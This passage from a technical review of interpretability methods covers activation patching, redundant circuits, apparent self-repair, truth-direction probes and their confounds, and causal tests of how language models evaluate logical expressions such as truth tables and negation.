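Two further experiments support this account. The model classified 83.1% of positive reviews correctly with a neutral name and 63.5% with the "negative" actor's name. Keeping the neutral name but patching in the signal along the identified path lowered accuracy to 72.1%, so the path accounts for more than half of the drop. Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point.

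For a propositional task, the equivalent would be a head that carries a truth word to the answer position and has the same effect whatever the operator and the other operand are. Disabling it should raise accuracy on conflict items and barely lower it on agreement items. GPT-2's copying heads do carry truth words to the answer position, and the late attention that works against "not" behaves in much the same way. But a truth word is part of the question, whereas an actor's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. A head that transmits truth words therefore counts as a shortcut only if its effect is also shown to stay the same when the operator changes.

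### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can produce the same behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning 12 times from different random starting points on each of three GPT-2 tasks. The resulting circuits matched the full model about equally well, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50–70% of their combined connections. At 60%, two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75. The researchers suggest that some connections are vital and others redundant.

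This is a serious problem for the claim that a particular set of heads is the circuit. It matters less for the question of shortcuts, which is about what information the answer depends on. If changing the operator's internal representation changes the answers as the truth table requires, on every row and from many source prompts, the model is using the operator, even if a second set of heads could do the same job. Without that test, even a unique set of heads would be weak evidence that the model uses the operator.

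### Components that appear to compensate

When researchers disable an important component, other components often seem to take over part of its function. This apparent self-repair can make the disabled component look less important than it is. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent self-repair isn't a response to the damage.

In each of the four models that they asked to judge factual statements, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the gap between True and False. Instead of just switching these neurons off, the researchers varied their activation on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value for the statement, at λ = −1 it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component r to the correct answer then followed a straight line:

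$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the main neuron's signal even in the undamaged model. Suppose the main neuron contributes 4λ to the gap and a later one contributes −λ, so the normal gap, at λ = 1, is 3. Setting λ to 0 removes the main neuron's contribution of 4, but the gap falls by only 3 because the later neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0. This rise looks like a repair, although no new component has become active.

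Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted intermediate values fairly well. I find this convincing for these components, but they were chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and the study covered only one task at one token position. Other cases may involve real backups. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that several heads read the same facts, so the information remains available when a few of them are disabled.

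A model may still copy a lot if disabling one suspected copying head has little effect. Researchers are less likely to miss a copying head if they patch in both directions and disable heads in groups.

### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Setting an activation to zero to remove its information can do this, because zero may be far outside the activation's usual range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart. The midpoint is 5, so on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting the neuron to zero means λ = −5 for the true statement and λ = +5 for the false one. This reverses the signal at five times its normal strength in the first case and strengthens it fivefold in the second. The model would strongly favour False on both statements, and an investigator might mistake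 that for a bias the neuron normally suppresses.

Nguyen and colleagues disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, and they acknowledge that the unusual activations this produces may have caused some of the damage. Using activations from real prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one head may then carry information from an "or" prompt while all the others still carry information from an "and" prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

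### Criteria for accepting an interpretation

None of this makes interventions useless, but it does mean that an interpretation should pass more than one test. The checks in these studies, together with the predictions for truth tables, suggest the following requirements for a claim that a component carries the operator:

1. **It predicts the rows that should not change.** The claim has to specify the answer for all four combinations of operands before the patch, including the two on which "and" and "or" agree.
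2. **It survives a change of source prompt.** An "or" taken from a prompt with other operands should have the same effect. Otherwise the component may hold the finished answer.
3. **It holds on new material.** Nguyen and colleagues chose heads on one set of problems and tested them on another, in three prompt formats.
4. **It beats a fair control.** Disabling random heads is a weak comparison if they come from unimportant layers. Nguyen and colleagues also drew the same number of random heads from each layer as in the set they were testing.
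5. **It applies to the full model.** Bhaskar and colleagues removed connections one at a time from both the circuit and the full model, and found that those important to the model were also important to the circuit.
6. **It accounts for errors.** A circuit that scores 80% like the full model but fails on different items has not captured what the model does.

The last requirement is particularly useful for finding shortcuts. If a model gets "True or False" wrong, patching should show whether the operator never reached the answer position or reached it but was outweighed by a copying head.

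## Reading truth values from hidden states

An investigator can also look for an expression's truth value directly in a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the expression is true. Probing takes less work than patching because the model runs only once per prompt. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

### Training a probe

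Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a standard procedure:

1. Run the model on statements labelled true or false, and save the residual stream at each statement's last token, at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average training activation, which leaves a vector $h$ for each statement.
3. Fit a vector of weights $w$ so that the predicted probability of "true" is high for true statements and low for false ones:

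$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

4. Test the probe on the 30% of statements held back from training.

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction. Step 4 is essential because a linear probe can fit almost any assignment of labels when it has fewer training examples than dimensions, so its accuracy on the training items means very little. Here, the training set of simple facts had 1,116 statements, while each activation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers.

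Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a random true item scores higher than a random false one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, 1 means it is perfect, and 0 means it is perfectly reversed.

### The probe may do the logic itself

Suppose an activation stores two operands separately, as $a$ and $b$ (1 for True, 0 for False), and the model never combines them. A probe trained on "and" items can still get every item right by learning to compute the "and" itself, using the score $a+b-1.5$, which is positive only when both operands are True.

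Including "or" doesn't solve the problem. If the activation also stores the operator as $o$ (1 for "or", 0 for "and"), the score $a+b+o-1.5$ has the right sign on all eight basic items. These are the same three votes as in the voting model, but here the probe adds them up. No weighted sum of separately stored operands gives xor, so if a linear probe can read xor at some layer, something before that layer combined the operands.

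A probe that reads only the truth words can also look good, especially by AUROC:

| What the score contains | Best accuracy on the eight items | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The last truth word | 75% | 0.75 |
| The number of True operands | 75% | 0.875 |
| The number of True operands, plus 1 for "or" | 100% | 1 |

AUROC can also hide a failure to transfer. If a probe trained on "and" counts True operands, it would rank all the "or" items correctly, for an AUROC of 1. But it would label "True or False" and "False or True" as false, so its accuracy would be 50%. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy is safer.

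### Two perfect probes that measure different things

Even a perfect score on balanced items doesn't show that a probe reads only the answer. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let $T$ be 1 when the right label is True, and let $N$ be 1 when some other, irrelevant property is present. For a truth table, $N$ could be whether the last truth word is True. Compare these two scores:

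$$s_1=T \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2=T+0.5N$$

True items score at least 1 on $s_2$ and false items score at most 0.5, so both scores rank every item correctly. Only $s_2$ changes when the last truth word changes but the answer doesn't. "True or False" and "False or True" can be used to check this, because a probe that depends only on the truth value should score them the same.

Klein measured this effect on ordinary text, with hundreds of probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of probes detected whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training reviews, the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service 90% of the time. Among the Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically tied with the best, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score between 54% and 83% of the way to the opposite class. Probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses had a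 nearly perfect AUROC, yet changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% of the gap between the professions for some probes and 42% for others.

Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the training data no longer linked the two properties. The link in the training set also mattered more than any link in ordinary language. Reviewers write "I" about equally often in good and bad reviews, but probes trained on data that tied "I" to bad reviews relied on it more than on negation words, which are more common in bad reviews.

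Training a truth-table probe equally on all eight basic items likewise rewards it for relying on the last truth word, which usually matches the answer. Repeating the conflict items until the word matches the answer only half the time removes that reward. Klein also found that choosing among probes by their AUROC on conflict items, instead of on all items, reduced reliance on the irrelevant property wherever that reliance had been large, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Conflict items can't be the only test, though, since a probe that always predicted the opposite of the last truth word would score perfectly on them.

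### Controls for a truth-table probe

The strictest control tests the probe on many pairs like "(True or False) and False" and "True or (False and False)", which no rule based on counts or positions can tell apart. For less closely matched items, an investigator can train a second classifier on the counts alone and measure how much better the probe does. The LessWrong post *whack a mole with a broken hammer* describes this check for a probe that tracked a sequence of events. The classifier fell to 53% when given only the words and their counts.

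Withholding an operator from training tests whether the probe reads a value common to all operators. When a probe trained on "and" and "or" is tested on xor, a score that counts True operands has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. Withholding templates tests whether the probe works across different wordings. Random splits test neither, because they put near-copies of the training prompts in the test set.

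To measure how much a probe can memorise, the investigator gives each template a random label, trains a new probe on these labels, and tests it on new items from the same templates. A high score means the probe can identify the template from the activations. If the items from some templates are mostly true, a probe could learn the real labels the same way. In the post, this control showed that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates. The investigator then moved to layer 18, although layer 4 had the best raw accuracy.

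An untrained network with random weights is another useful comparison, since even random layers mix their inputs, and a random non-linear layer can make xor readable without any training in logic. In the post, the untrained model scored much lower than the trained one, but that isn't guaranteed. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed a dead fish "responding" to photographs of people.

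### How far a truth direction carries

Poulis and colleagues tested whether one direction works across tasks, layers and prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on their simplest factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," in nearly the reverse of the correct order. At those layers it apparently detected whether the city and country belonged together, and "not" did not yet affect the result. By the middle layers the same kind of probe handled negation well.

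It also generalized to conjunctions of two facts. This is weaker evidence that the model computes "and" than it looks, because adding up the evidence for each fact would also rank every true conjunction above every false one. Disjunctions and xors of the same facts would be a better test.

Counting was harder. The truth of "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which requires only two separate checks, became readable about as early as that of simple facts. But a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the truth of the longer statements was partly readable along a different direction. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from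 that of statement length.

Instructions also changed the truth direction. Adding a question about correctness before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the one for the fact alone. Probes trained with differently worded questions agreed closely with each other, even though one question asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asked whether the model was "able to evaluate" the statement. This agreement counts against the probes having merely picked up the answer words named in the prompt. A probe trained on bare statements may fail on the same statements inside a question, but that failure is not evidence that the model cannot evaluate them.

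### Decoding validity and then removing it

A truth value read from a model's hidden states is evidence of how the model reaches its answer only if changing that value changes the answer. For example, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* found that several signals about nesting were readable in the networks it examined but had different causal roles.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) combined probes with a causal test on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Each item had a rule ("if A then B"), a fact and a conclusion. The models had to answer 1 if the argument was valid and 2 if it wasn't, without writing any reasoning.

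| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | yes |
| not A | not B | no |
| B | A | no |
| not B | not A | yes |

This is a good design for a probe because validity is the xor of two features, whether the argument contains "not" and whether its fact mentions A. Half the arguments with each feature are valid, and a linear probe can't compute validity from the two features if they are stored separately. The full set had 10,720 items in 14 styles of wording, half of them with nonsense words.

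Validity was almost perfectly readable by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma. Kean and Boix-Adsera then searched for the fewest directions that preserved the model's answers when they replaced the rest of the activations with an average from neutral text. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one at layer 21 of Gemma. With only these directions kept, accuracy was 96–99% on new content, withheld wordings and nonsense words. Removing only these directions cut accuracy from 97–99% to about 50%, while general knowledge, memory and arithmetic barely declined.

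The nonsense words help rule out plausibility as the explanation. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that believable content swayed the validity judgments of all ten models it tested. The Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models in that study were still right 81% to 91% of the time without writing out their reasoning.

Several of the unaffected tasks also used the answers 1 and 2, so the directions in the middle layers didn't simply encode those two digits. In the last layer tested in Qwen, the directions did simply encode the digits. Removing those directions reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 0% when the answers were 1 and 2, but did no damage when the same questions used A and B. A probe for True and False near the end of a model could likewise be detecting the word the model is about to output. Changing the answer labels would reveal this.

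The directions that Kean and Boix-Adsera describe as core machinery for logic may only carry the result of the inference to later layers. The search selected whichever directions preserved the model's output, and one or two numbers per token can hardly encode a rule, a fact and a conclusion. This interpretation fits Qwen best, where the two directions separate valid arguments from invalid ones. In Gemma, the activations also clustered by argument form, so they may also have contained some of the intermediate steps.

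One of their control tasks had a flaw they would have missed without a shortcut check. The model had to judge whether an invented creature belonged to a category. In an early version, every question whose answer was false named a category missing from the premises, so answering "true" whenever the category appeared there got all 800 questions right. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version and 73.6% on the corrected one.

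### Truth words as an answer channel

Truth words can also serve as the probe. In an attention head, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key helps determine how much the first attends to the second. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, place "true" or "false" after a statement and compute, for one head,

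$$S(\text{answer})=q_{\text{answer}}\cdot k_{\text{statement}}$$

The key comes from the statement's last token, and the higher of the two scores gives the answer. This is equivalent to taking the sign of $(q_{\text{true}}-q_{\text{false}})\cdot k_{\text{statement}}$, so the method is a linear probe whose direction comes from the model itself. The investigator chooses only the head, using 600 labelled examples, and tests it on other examples.

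According to the abstract, the chosen heads predicted validity up to 14% better than the model's own output probabilities. The detailed results on PrOntoQA-OOD, a set of deductions about invented categories, vary much more. Each cell below gives the head's accuracy, then the model's.

| Model | One if-then step | Five if-then steps | Five steps, mixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B Chat | 97.8% / 89.4% | 91.1% / 74.1% | 69.6% / 47.9% |
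| LLaMA 3.1 8B base | 89.1% / 59.4% | 68.5% / 72.1% | 69.9% / 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 100% / 99.9% | 99.2% / 85.0% | 81.0% / 77.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.9% / 100% | 99.4% / 97.6% | 86.3% / 82.5% |

One of LLaMA 2's heads separated true from false statements fairly well, even though the model's 48% accuracy looks like guessing. As with the six base models and "not", the model had information about the right answer that didn't determine its output. Part of the gap may arise because the method picks a head that works well on labelled examples, whereas the model's answers weren't corrected for a constant preference for one answer. *RBCorr* showed that such a correction can raise accuracy considerably. A fair comparison would use the same 600 examples to correct the model's logits.

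The premises in these deductions contain no truth words to copy, and Tulchinskii and colleagues paired every statement with its negation, so the word "not" alone couldn't indicate the label. A strong match between "true" and a statement can therefore carry the result of a deduction to the answer. A token shortcut depends on how the model uses the truth words among the operands, so heads that respond to truth words at the answer position aren't evidence of one by themselves.

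An attention head that predicts truth values accurately isn't proof of reasoning. Head 22.16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was among the best on some PrOntoQA-OOD problems, but it was right only 24% to 34% of the time on a second benchmark. If the head tracked truth, its answers would not reverse when the dataset changed. The causal evidence is also weak. Disabling the ten best heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered accuracy on one-step problems from 86.3% to 81.4%, while disabling ten random heads lowered it to 84.7%. On one-step problems with mixed rules, disabling the ten best heads raised accuracy from 60.2% to 63.8%.

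### Negation with invented words

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues looked for a model's representation of a logical operator rather than of the answer. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct an activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. GPT-2 small scored near chance on their synthetic logic task and relied on which words were present, so they moved to Gemma-2-27B. They built the prompts from invented words so the model couldn't answer from world knowledge.

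A small set of features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". These features are therefore unlikely to detect only the word "not", but they could still detect negative words in general rather than logical negation. Intervening on them inverted the model's logical state, which is stronger evidence that they represent logical negation. Disabling early features also weakened later representations by about 40%, leaving much of the later signal in place. Testing double negation would help distinguish the two explanations, because "not not A" contains more negative words than "A" but has the same truth value.

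### Control models that lack the mechanism

A pattern that looks like reasoning can also appear in a model that wasn't built to reason that way. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in hidden "thoughts", which are activations fed back into the network instead of written words. Earlier work had inferred from these thoughts that the models search several paths of a graph at once and store intermediate results when doing arithmetic.

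Researchers trained versions of GPT-2 small, including a control that replaced the feedback with fixed learned tokens but kept the same training schedule. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, one of the models with feedback. On arithmetic, the control's thoughts matched the correct intermediate results more often than those of CODI, the model for which the scratchpad had been proposed.

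Removing the thoughts at test time gave a different picture for each task:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, the search pattern could be read from the models' thoughts, but the models didn't need those thoughts. On arithmetic, the models did need their thoughts, Coconut most of all. Aswal and colleagues also patched the thoughts, because a model that can do without a thought can still be influenced by it when it is present. Patching had almost no effect on the graph task.

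The same kind of control would work for truth tables. An investigator could train one small network to evaluate expressions and an identical one to repeat the last truth word of the same expressions, a task that doesn't require the operator. If a probe read the value of each expression equally well from both networks, its success on the first would not be evidence that the network had learned to evaluate operators.
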